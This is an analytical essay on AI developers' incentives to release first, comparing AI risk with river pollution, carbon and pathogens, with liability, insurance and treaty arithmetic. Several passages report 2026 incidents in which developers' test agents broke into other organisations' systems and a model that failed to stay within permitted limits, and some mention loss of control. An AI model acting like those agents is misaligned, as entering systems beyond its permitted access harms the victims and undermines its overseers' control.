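In the worked example, suppose a foreign developer has a 50% chance of doing the same harm during the year whatever the American company does. If the American company delays, it then removes only 6 of the 12 in expected harm. Early release is better if users gain more than 2.

The US government may also value the lead itself. For the world as a whole, that value counts only if other countries are better off with America ahead, since otherwise one country gains what another loses. McBride and Thierer believe other countries are better off that way, because China would likely use its influence to weaken privacy and accountability.

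### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers significantly, and getting ahead adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri has good evidence against the first assumption. On a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing partly to cheaper computing, openly released models and researchers who move between employers.

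These figures are old for a field that changes so fast, but Sacks's June 2026 estimate of the lead is also in months. A lead that short is less valuable and easier to lose. Amodei has proposed a 90-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one. If that wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days while China carried on, it would use up a third to a half of a lead of six to nine months, and two or three waits would use up all of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

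China's speed also depends partly on America's. If Chinese developers learn from American models and researchers, slower American progress gives them less to copy. In the worked example, the 50% chance of foreign harm was fixed, but an American delay might lower it and so increase *f*.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment and innovation, but much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. An audit might delay a developer only briefly, whereas a compulsory waiting period is meant to slow developers down.

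On the third assumption, he argues that a race without rules makes cyberattacks more likely now and biological weapons easier to obtain later, and could eventually produce systems that nobody can control. These dangers would threaten the leading country too. If he is right, the United States has a selfish reason to limit its own developers even when China does not, but only to prevent harms that Chinese models would not cause anyway. Preventing the other harms requires China's agreement. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with President Xi's position, so American refusal may be closing off an agreement that the administration says is impossible.

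### Rules that may fit badly

Cowen argued in October 2026 that AI could remain lightly regulated for now because later rules may become excessive. He thinks rules have become excessive in much of the American economy, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), though he offered no data. He does not oppose all action, since Townhall lists him as a signatory of "We Must Act Now", an open letter calling for an immediate response to AI.

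Others doubt that governments know enough to write good rules. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues that governments are regulating AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks (*Steven Sinofsky*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). McBride and Thierer ask who would decide what "safe" means in a treaty, since people disagree about it even within one country. They also fear that limits on what an AI system can do would restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

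A rule designed for the largest developers may work badly for other companies. Sacks shared the smaller developers' complaint about the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen give safety advocates' usual answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

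TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would apply existing liability law first, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks liability and competition already give companies enough reason to be careful. Liability law works without anyone having to predict the harm, but it is weakest against the largest disasters. Competition can also lead companies to race to release their systems.

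Waiting for a disaster might also produce worse rules. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that an accident could cause a furious public reaction and excessive regulation. People who fear clumsy law therefore have some reason to support a modest law now. They could ask for one that expires after two years unless Congress renews it, which would answer much of Cowen's worry about rules that grow and never go away.

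## What a developer gains by releasing first and how much of the harm it bears

The four views differ partly because they make different assumptions about how much a developer gains by releasing early and how much of the harm it bears. In the worked example, the gain was 4 and the developer's share of the harm was *s*, but neither value came from a real company. Evidence is easier to find for the gain than for the harm.

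### Why going first might pay

In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed earlier research and found much the same sources of advantage that Askell and colleagues later listed for AI: a technical lead, which can come from experience as well as patents, early claims on scarce resources, and customers who find it hard to switch. But a later company can copy the pioneer, wait to see what customers want, or enter with newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change.

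An AI developer with many users can see what people ask for and where its model fails, and use this to improve the next one. It has to keep some of their data to do so, which customers may dislike. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.)

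Computing power is the scarce resource in AI. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A company that reserves this much capacity may leave less for others, although SpaceXAI chose to sell to Anthropic even though the two are rival developers.

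Switching costs are harder to judge. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so a business can send it fewer requests next month without cancelling anything. But the business may have written its software and trained its staff around one model, which would make it hard to switch.

A developer can also use its best model to build the next one, even without customers. thezvi reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. This does not necessarily make a small lead unbeatable.

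Suppose each model helps build the next, so that capability doubles every four months, and the follower is two months behind on the same path. When the leader's capability is 100, the follower's is 71. A year later they are at 800 and 566. The gap has grown from 29 to 234, which makes each month of lead more valuable, but the follower is still two months behind. The lag stays the same however fast capability grows, as long as each company's rate of progress depends only on its own capability. The lead in months grows only if the leader also gets an extra advantage, such as more computing power, and it shrinks if the follower can copy.

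### What happened to earlier pioneers

In the early 1980s, business schools taught companies to be first to market. Some of the evidence for this advice was poor. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) points out that the main databases left out failed companies and relied on companies to describe themselves. In one database, 52% of firms said they were pioneers.

Golder and Tellis instead used published historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. For 36 of these categories, they identified both the first company to sell the product and the "early leader", the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

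| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. The gap averaged five years in categories that began after the Second World War, where the typical pioneer led for only five years. For example, Remington-Rand sold the first mainframe computer in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

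Golder and Tellis thought early leaders did well because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it. If AI is similar, the reward goes to the company that builds the market, which may not be the first to release a capability. The comparison is loose, because many of the product categories they studied were household goods such as nappies and razors. The study also did not separate the effect of going first from the effects of price, advertising and good management.

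Later research also found disadvantages to being first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2003 study in which being first lowered long-term profits on average. Other researchers found that pioneers do best when the market and its technology change slowly. Europe's early mobile phone operators lost their advantage in market share and profit when a new generation of networks arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often where later entrants benefit more from newer technology, and do worse where buyers care most about quality.

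AI changes quickly and its buyers care a lot about quality, so these findings suggest a weak advantage from releasing first. The main exception is a product that becomes more useful as more people join, such as a social network, because even a good imitation has trouble attracting users. More users improve a chatbot's answers only through what the developer learns from them. Lieberman now says that "we certainly can't argue being first is better", only that it is better in some circumstances.

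### How long the technical lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

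These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay in the lead for longer by replacing its own best model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's scores and release dates, only Google displaced OpenAI between September 2024 and June 2026, and it did so twice, for about three weeks each time. Anthropic released a model that beat OpenAI's best on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI released a slightly better one the same day.

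Citing the seven-week figure as evidence that first place changes hands constantly is therefore an overstatement. OpenAI's long run in first place is also less impressive than it looks. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Another edition of Epoch AI's table puts Google ahead for a further two weeks in February and March 2026. Epoch also did not score Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, so the top-ranked company may not have had the strongest model. Several companies were close enough that each could reasonably hope to lead next, which affects whether they can agree on a limit.

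Followers catch up with the leading AI developers in months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These lags measure how long a follower takes to reach the same score. A developer that wants to charge a premium for a new capability therefore has about four months before businesses can run something similar themselves, though customers may stay if they value the developer's reliability or service enough.

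### What the lead is worth in sales

OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for most of 2023, but this early lead did not keep Anthropic out of the market. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion.

Sales respond to model quality more slowly than rankings do. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, when thezvi thinks its models fell behind in practical use. Some people attribute the slowdown to the season instead. If thezvi is right, growth slowed as the models slipped, but enough customers stayed for revenue to keep rising. A commercial lead can outlast a technical one because new work goes to whichever model is best at the time,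 while existing work moves later or not at all.

Anthropic's prospectus put its "net revenue retention" at about 900%, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total, even after counting those who left. This doesn't necessarily show loyalty, because in a market growing this fast the same customers may also be spending far more with rivals. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, and the company warned that large customers might cut their spending.

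If a six-week delay to new models pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, the growth figures imply that revenue in a quarter like the third would be roughly 16%, or $2.7 billion, lower. The true loss would probably be smaller, because some of the growth came from customers finding new uses for models they already had. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 11%, $2.7 billion in sales would produce about $0.3 billion in operating profit, although the lost profit could be higher because research costs do not rise with each sale.

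Only part of this loss would come from giving up first-mover advantage, so the company might lose much less than $2.7 billion under a rule that also made its rivals wait.

### Harm to users

Customers can make a developer bear some of the harm by refusing to buy. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that business customers react within months to faults they notice. They are less likely to react to a rare danger that has not yet appeared, or to one that would mainly hurt other people.

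A user who suffers a loss can also sue, although a contract may limit what the developer has to pay. Insurance can make such claims easier to settle. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that major insurers have begun trying out policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. The victim and the amount lost are fairly easy to identify in these cases, so insurers can learn what to charge, and they can pay without first working out which company in a long chain was at fault.

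Insurance affects the developer's choices only if the premium depends on its behaviour. Suppose a careful developer can expect claims of $5 million a year and a careless one $20 million. If an insurer cannot tell them apart and charges both $12.5 million, the careless developer saves nothing by taking more care. An insurer that inspects its customers can charge them different amounts, but inspection requires the same access to a company's work that outside evaluators want.

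### Harm to outsiders

Outsiders don't buy from the developer, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. They can sue, but they usually have to show that the developer did something wrong or sold a defective product, and that this caused their loss. Tran argues that this is difficult with AI because the systems are hard to interpret, change over time and often involve several companies. The European Union has revised its general law on defective products, partly in response to such problems, but it never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive.

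Some of the cost to outsiders comes from fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and repair such flaws before a wider release. Finding a flaw is a benefit if the software's owner fixes it before criminals find it. But the owner pays for the repair on a timetable an AI developer helped to set, and has no obvious claim against that developer if it cannot finish in time.

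Claims are harder still when they cross borders. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's court should hear it and whose law should apply. Tran also imagines a firm in South East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may have a reasonable claim against the local firm, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The patient's country may also have weaker courts or a less developed insurance market.

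The effect on *s* can be large enough to change the developer's decision. In the worked example, early release was worth 4 to the developer and caused expected harm of 12. Suppose the developer is American, and 4 of the harm falls on Americans, who recover 60% of their losses, and 8 on people abroad, who recover 10%. The developer then expects to pay 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2, which is less than 4, so it releases early. If people abroad could recover even 25%, it would expect to pay 4.4 and would wait.

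Tran points to treaties on nuclear accidents and funds for people injured by vaccines, which offer ways to pay victims without the usual proof of fault. States could apply similar principles to AI, but Tran doubts they will agree to do so while they see AI as an arms race. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should financially back private companies whose products, unlike vaccines, may not clearly serve the public.

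### Harm to rivals

A developer that releases first may take customers from its rivals. The rivals lose money, but the law generally treats this as fair competition, and the customers who switched are presumably better off. The rivals' lost business is part of the developer's gain and should not count as external harm.

An accident at one company can bring inquiries and strict laws for companies that had nothing to do with it. If four equal companies each have to spend $1 billion a year to comply with a new law after one of them causes an accident, the company at fault bears only a quarter of the total cost. Its rivals therefore have a reason to want minimum standards for everyone, including themselves, though a weaker one if they also gain customers from the company at fault.

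### When the harm is more than a company can pay

A company's assets limit how much it can pay in damages, but this limit matters less for a large company. Its shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares, but those shares may be worth a great deal. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it filed its prospectus. For a company of that value and one worth $10 billion, the table shows the largest share of the harm that the owners could bear if the courts held the company fully liable.

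| Size of the harm | Company worth $1.5 trillion | Company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | 15% | 0.1% |

Liability could therefore restrain a very valuable first mover even when the harm would be among the worst industrial disasters in history. It would do far less to restrain a small follower with a similar model. This is a problem for laws that exempt small developers, since those companies may have the least to lose.

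Once the harm exceeds what a company is worth, a bigger disaster costs its owners nothing extra. A company worth $10 billion loses everything whether the harm is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. It still has a reason to make such a disaster less likely, but no financial reason to make one smaller, for instance by ensuring that it can shut down a model quickly.

A disaster could also destroy much of the market value of the owners' shares in Anthropic without producing any money to compensate victims, because that value rests on profits that investors expect in the future. thezvi estimates that the company had $131 billion on hand. It had also promised roughly $800 billion to its computing suppliers, who could make claims alongside the victims in a bankruptcy. A liability law might therefore give the company good reason to be careful and still leave most victims unpaid.

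Governments could require developers to hold insurance, but private insurers also have limited funds. Tran notes that after a nuclear accident, the state may have to pay for losses beyond what insurers cover. Victims then receive more, but taxpayers take over part of the risk, and the developer has less reason to be careful unless it pays the state for this protection. For AI, nobody knows how much to charge, because insurers set premiums by using past losses to estimate the probability and size of future ones, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

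### Catastrophe shared by everyone

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety work. Companies tend to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later. But thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how large Anthropic's leaders think the risk is.

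If a company counts only money, it bears a tiny share of the harm from a disaster that kills everyone. At $1 million for each of eight billion people, far below the values that rich countries' governments often use for a life, the total loss is $8,000 trillion. A company worth $1.5 trillion would bear about 0.02% of it. Liability would add nothing, since there would be no courts to award damages and nobody to receive them.

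The people who run the company would lose their own lives and families in a catastrophe, which may matter much more to them than the share price. How much this restrains them depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is and whether they believe holding back would save them if a rival carried on.

### Who paid for the 2026 incidents

The incidents in which test agents entered other organisations' systems give some evidence of who bears the harm in practice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage in August. Hugging Face therefore had to discover the attack and begin dealing with it before OpenAI knew of its part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, Anadolu Agency reported.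 It is unclear what these organisations spent on investigating and repairing the damage, or whether either developer compensated them.

The harm to the developers was mostly delay. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. After a further incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

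Some of these delays may have been expensive. By the method used above for Anthropic, a two-week delay would cost a company growing at the same rate up to $0.9 billion of revenue in a quarter. The cleanup probably cost Hugging Face and the other organisations less than that. If so, a developer can lose more from an incident than the victims do, and *s* in the worked example would be above 1. A developer may therefore lose more than the harm it does in a small, public incident, but far less than the harm it does in a catastrophe.

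But the developers' losses did not compensate the victims. The losses were also largely voluntary, and each company had its own reasons to pause, such as preventing a worse incident that might have hurt it directly. A company that had less money, or was more convinced that its rivals were about to overtake it, might have carried on.

Public inquiries are harder for a company to avoid. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official told Reuters. Axios reported that the commission's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have been the only reason for it. Even if an inquiry ends without a penalty, a company has to pay lawyers and its executives have to spend time responding.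 Some of this burden also falls on companies that had no incident.

A developer faces these consequences only if someone finds out about the incident. If it expects to stop training and answer to senators after every incident it discovers, it has some reason not to look hard. OpenAI could not have kept the July attack secret, because the victim had already announced it. If a victim never noticed an incident, the developer would face no consequences unless its own staff or an outside evaluator reported it.

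## How AI risk differs from water or pollution crossing a border

The victim of an attack by AI agents may have to find out whose agents they were. A country downstream seldom has this problem, because the water comes from a known direction. Much of the evidence for the view that first movers resist limits because others bear the risk comes from rivers, and it is weaker wherever AI risk works differently. For some harms, a gas or a contagious disease is a better comparison.

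| | River | Carbon dioxide | Contagious pathogen | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the direction fixed? | Yes, downhill | No, it spreads worldwide | No, it follows its hosts | No, it depends on who releases and who is exposed |
| Does harm return to its source? | Seldom | Yes, in part | Often | Sometimes, and always in a global catastrophe |
| Is it used up or copied? | Water is used up | Neither; it builds up in the air | Copied by infection | Copied at little cost |
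| Can people meter and trace it? | Yes, at the border | Emissions fairly well, damage poorly | Cases fairly well, origin often poorly | Poorly |
| Is harm steady or rare and extreme? | Mostly steady | Slow and cumulative, with some risk of extremes | Steady for some diseases, extreme for pandemics | Both |
| Can anyone stop it at a border or recall it? | Only the country upstream can hold it back | No | Border checks may delay it | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one |

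### One-way and shared harm

A one-way externality affects others but not the party that caused it, while a shared externality affects everyone, including that party. Carbon dioxide emissions are close to a purely shared harm, since a tonne released in Ohio warms Ohio as well as Bangladesh.

Suppose four countries can each gain 4 units by polluting, and each one's pollution causes 12 units of harm. If they pollute the air, the harm spreads equally among them. Each bears only 3 units of the harm it causes, so each pollutes. If they lie along a river, each country's pollution harms the countries downstream equally, and the last country's waste flows out to sea without harming any of them. The table shows each country's result when all four pollute. A rule that stopped them all would bring every figure to zero.

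| | River | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Top country | +4 | −8 |
| Second country | 0 | −8 |
| Third country | −6 | −8 |
| Last country | −18 | −8 |

All four countries would gain from a rule about the air, so none would need to be paid to accept it. On the river, the country furthest upstream would lose 4 under the rule, so it would want something in return. The two countries furthest downstream lose a combined 24 without the rule and could easily afford to pay.

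According to *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (Mitchell and Keilbach, 2001), countries that harm one another equally tend to make narrow agreements in which each limits itself because the others do. When the harm runs from upstream to downstream, countries tend to use linkage, which ties the agreement to rewards or penalties on another issue.

Some AI harms fall only on other countries, while others also reach the developer's own. Biased software in a foreign court hurts the people on trial there and nobody in the developer's country. Cyberattacks are less one-sided, because a criminal with a capable model can attack a bank in the developer's own city. Countries in arms races have always risked being overtaken or starting a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a third risk new: countries racing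 to build AI far more capable than people could lose control of it, and the winner would then suffer along with everyone else.

A single treaty for all of AI may therefore be a poor fit. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) sorts AI risks by the kind of cooperation problem they create and recommends separate agreements on specific problems, such as autonomous weapons.

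Shared harm doesn't automatically restrain the country that causes it. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If the harm in the worked example fell equally on everyone, Americans would bear about 0.5 of the 12, far less than the 4 that early release is worth. If the expected harm were above 100, their share would exceed 4, and the US government would have a selfish reason to hold its developers back, which it would not have if harm of any size fell only on other countries.

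A public good, such as a stable climate, is available to everyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses an older term, "privileged group", for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. A state facing expected harm above 100 would be such an actor only if no rival was about to cause the same disaster anyway.

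In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that AI safety advocates misunderstand the politics when they treat international governance as a coordination problem. He also thinks a "wake-up call" is becoming less likely to change matters as policymakers get used to AI progress. His objection is sound for one-way harms, since the country causing them has no reason to coordinate. It is also serious for shared harms if the governments that matter don't believe in them, because governments act on the harm they expect.

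### Models are copied, water is used up

The United States and Mexico could settle part of their dispute over the Rio Grande with a fixed annual quantity, because water that irrigates a field in New Mexico cannot also irrigate one in Chihuahua. An AI model has no such limit, since one customer's use leaves it intact for others. Under Blomquist and colleagues' definitions, a model is a "club good" if its owner sells access to it, because the owner can also shut people out. Once the owner publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can no longer shut anyone out.

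States therefore can't divide an AI capability the way they divide a river's water. They can decide when it appears and who may use it, or ration the computing power behind it, which is limited.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the speed of spread as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, because models spread easily once their weights are public. A pathogen is the closest comparison in this respect, although it spreads without anyone choosing to copy it, while a model still needs somebody's computers. Rendall and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems will copy themselves and come to outnumber people, which would make AI more like a pathogen.

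A copied model can also be used to harm the country that developed it, whereas a river carries a factory's pollution only downstream. After an American developer publishes a model, someone in a country with no AI industry can use it against an American hospital.

### Measuring the harm

If a river carries 100 tonnes of waste a day into a country and 130 tonnes out, the country has added at least 30. The downstream neighbour can test the water on its own side of the border without asking permission. Harm from carbon dioxide is harder to trace, because governments can estimate emissions from the fuel a country burns but can't link a particular flood to a particular power station.

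Even the first of these measurements is difficult for AI. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. If a criminal used AI to plan an attack and five models could have helped, the victim may be unable to tell which one did. A first mover can also refuse to show inspectors its code and training data, whereas a country upstream can't stop its neighbour from testing the water.

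Catastrophes are also difficult to measure because we would learn little about the risk from ten years without one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the world would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If it were 3% a year, the chance would still be about 74%. By contrast, anyone testing a river would discover within weeks that it was three times as dirty as the neighbour claimed. First movers and risk bearers can therefore disagree honestly about AI risk for a long time.

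More is also at stake with AI than on most rivers. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), AI poses a danger of human extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and limiting it would sacrifice short-term economic benefits, as environmental rules can.

A country that feared a disaster nobody had yet seen might appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that states should act against serious threats before they have scientific certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds fairly strong support for the principle in international law. But it is unclear whether the principle requires states to act or only justifies their acting. If it only justifies action, countries that bear the risk can't use it to force a first mover to wait.

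### Borders and recall

A country can refuse an AI service by blocking a website or denying the company a licence, whereas a downstream country can't refuse a river. Doing so protects people who would otherwise have relied on the service's bad advice, but it does much less against an attacker who uses the same service from abroad.

When a factory stops polluting, the river usually begins to recover. A developer can likewise switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. Nobody can recall carbon dioxide either, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. But each extra tonne does only a little harm, and governments have time to change course. With a downloadable model, they may not have that chance after the day of release, so a limit has to apply before then.

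### Direct harm and competitive harm

Economists separate harm that acts directly from harm that works through prices and competition. Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* traces the distinction to a debate between the 1920s and the 1940s. The participants, of whom Jacob Viner was a leading one, called direct effects "technological" and price effects "pecuniary". According to Lagueux, Tibor Scitovsky, in *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954), was among those who insisted that a genuine externality must be direct, meaning that "it does not operate through the market mechanism".

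Suppose waste from a factory kills half the fish in a lake. A fishery there catches less with the same boats, and nobody gains what it has lost. If instead a second fishery opens nearby and the price of fish falls, the first one also loses money, but its customers pay less. *Which is a sign of the market working* argues that the second kind of harm is a sign of a healthy market, and gives the example of supermarkets that install self-checkout machines and need fewer cashiers.

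By this reasoning, an AI release that takes work from translators does competitive harm, just as one that takes customers from a rival does. The people who lose may still want a limit, and their government may agree, but they are asking for protection from competition, unlike a hospital that wants protection from cyberattacks.

The two kinds of harm are harder to separate when rivals are racing. In the worked example, early release was worth 10 to a developer and waiting was worth 6. Suppose a rival faces the same choice but bears 40% of the harm from its own release, or 4.8. It would wait, because early release would leave it with 5.2, less than the 6 from waiting.

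Now suppose another company releases first. If the rival waited, it would enter a crowded market late, so waiting is worth only 4. Releasing early is worth 9 before harm and 4.2 after subtracting the rival's share of the harm, so it releases early. Competition has reduced the rival's own payoff from 6 to 4.2. But its hurried release also causes 12 of expected harm, of which 7.2 falls on outsiders. The first company has therefore pushed its rival into doing direct harm, although it affected the rival only through the market.

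The usual reason for ignoring competitive harm, that one party's loss is another's gain, doesn't apply here because the rival doesn't bear all the damage its own release causes. If it had to bear the full 12, it would keep waiting and would lose only sales from the first company's release.

River disputes have no real equivalent of preemption. Pollution from upstream doesn't make the downstream country pollute more. Countries do sometimes rush to build dams before a neighbour claims the water, but they are competing for a fixed supply, and the upstream country stays upstream whatever the outcome.

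### When roles change

The leading AI developer may fall behind within months and then bear the risk from someone else's release. In the worked example, a first mover that bore a quarter of the harm gained 1 from early release, and everyone else lost 9. Suppose a company or state doesn't know whether it will make the next early release, and the probability that it will is *p*. With only two actors, the one that isn't first loses the full 9.

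Without a rule, the actor can expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*). A rule that makes both actors wait leaves it with 0. It therefore gains from the rule when

9(1 − *p*) > *p*, that is, when *p* < 0.9.

Without the rule, the actor would lose an average of 4 if it had a 50% chance of going first, and would still lose an average of 1 if it had an 80% chance. A country at the top of a river always goes first, so its *p* is always 1.

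The result depends heavily on assuming that one actor bears the whole 9. If it bears only *h* when another actor goes first, it gains from the rule when *p* is below *h*/(1 + *h*).

| Loss when another actor goes first, in billions of dollars | The actor gains from a rule if its chance of going first is below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% |

A large state that counts harm to all its citizens could be near the top of the table, while a company that counts only direct harm is likely to be near the bottom. Each of four equally matched companies has a 25% chance of going first, so each would support a limit only if it expected to lose more than about $330 million from a rival's release. Lost sales can make up much of that sum if the limit would prevent them. A company may therefore support a limit mainly because it fears being overtaken.

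Users' gains could change the answer. In the earlier case where users gained 9 from early release, everyone else as a group lost nothing. An actor that shared equally in those gains and losses would therefore oppose the rule if it had any chance of going first.

The calculation also assumes that the rule binds every actor, that each one considers only its average gain or loss, and that each judges its chances correctly. Suppose each of the four companies would gain 1 by going first and lose 1 if another did. With a 25% chance of going first, each loses an average of 0.5 without a rule. If each wrongly believes its chance is 60%, it expects to gain 0.2, so all four oppose a rule that would help them.

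An actor that already has its next release ready knows it will lose 1 now under the rule, and it can recover that loss only if the rule lasts. If it has an 80% chance of leading on each later release and would lose 9 whenever another actor leads, the rule gains it an average of 1 per later release, so it breaks even after one. If its chance of leading is 40% and it would lose only 1 when another leads, the average gain is 0.2 and it needs five later releases to break even. A temporary limit that ends before the break-even point therefore leaves whoever was ahead at the start worse off.

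If an actor expects to stay first, the possibility of changing roles gives it no reason to agree to a rule. At *p* = 0.95 in the two-actor case, it gains an average of 0.5 from each release without the rule. Rendall and colleagues discuss the belief that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. A government that held this belief and expected to win might never expect to need protection from a rival's release. It would still need protection from its own AI, because losing control of that AI would hurt it whether or not it was first.

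A state might also sign a treaty while unsure of its chances and leave once it gets ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. A state's reasons for staying in a river treaty can change too, but an AI treaty would face this problem whenever a different state took the lead. A long notice period would help, since a state would have to decide to leave before it knew whether it would still be ahead when the withdrawal took effect.

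### Countries that remain exposed

Most countries have almost no chance (*p*) of making the next early release. It matters little to them whether OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, or even whether China overtakes the United States. They are exposed to the harm whoever releases first, just as a town below the meeting point of two rivers floods whichever one rises. Such a country therefore gains from a binding rule whenever its expected harm from early release exceeds its benefit.

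Blomquist and colleagues note that the gap between countries that build the most advanced AI and those that mainly use it can leave decisions about safety to a few governments. In this respect, AI risk resembles a river that crosses a border. But countries exposed to AI risk don't necessarily ask for strict rules. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states have worried more about regulating AI too much than too little. They may value what AI offers their own citizens, or hope to attract the industry.

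### Which river lessons apply

Treaties can change behaviour even when harm runs one way. Resources' *Dam Construction on International Rivers* reports some evidence that a treaty may almost cancel the effect of free riding, the tendency to build dams where a neighbour bears part of the harm. The estimate is uncertain because there are few international river basins to compare, and relations between the countries may explain some of the treaty's apparent effect. Fan (2025), in *Dam Thy Neighbor*, measured lights at night from 2001 to 2013 and found that dams reduced the growth of lights downstream by about 2% of the average, both within countries and across borders. The harm across borders depended on relations between the countries. It would be unwise to expect a treaty between the United States and China to work as well as one between friendly neighbours.

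The duty to warn neighbours about planned works also has some use for AI. A dam is hard to remove and a published model cannot be recalled, so the warning has to come before construction or release. But a government loses little by announcing a dam, whereas a developer that announces a release date tells its rivals how long they have to beat it. Confidential notice to a regulator would avoid this.

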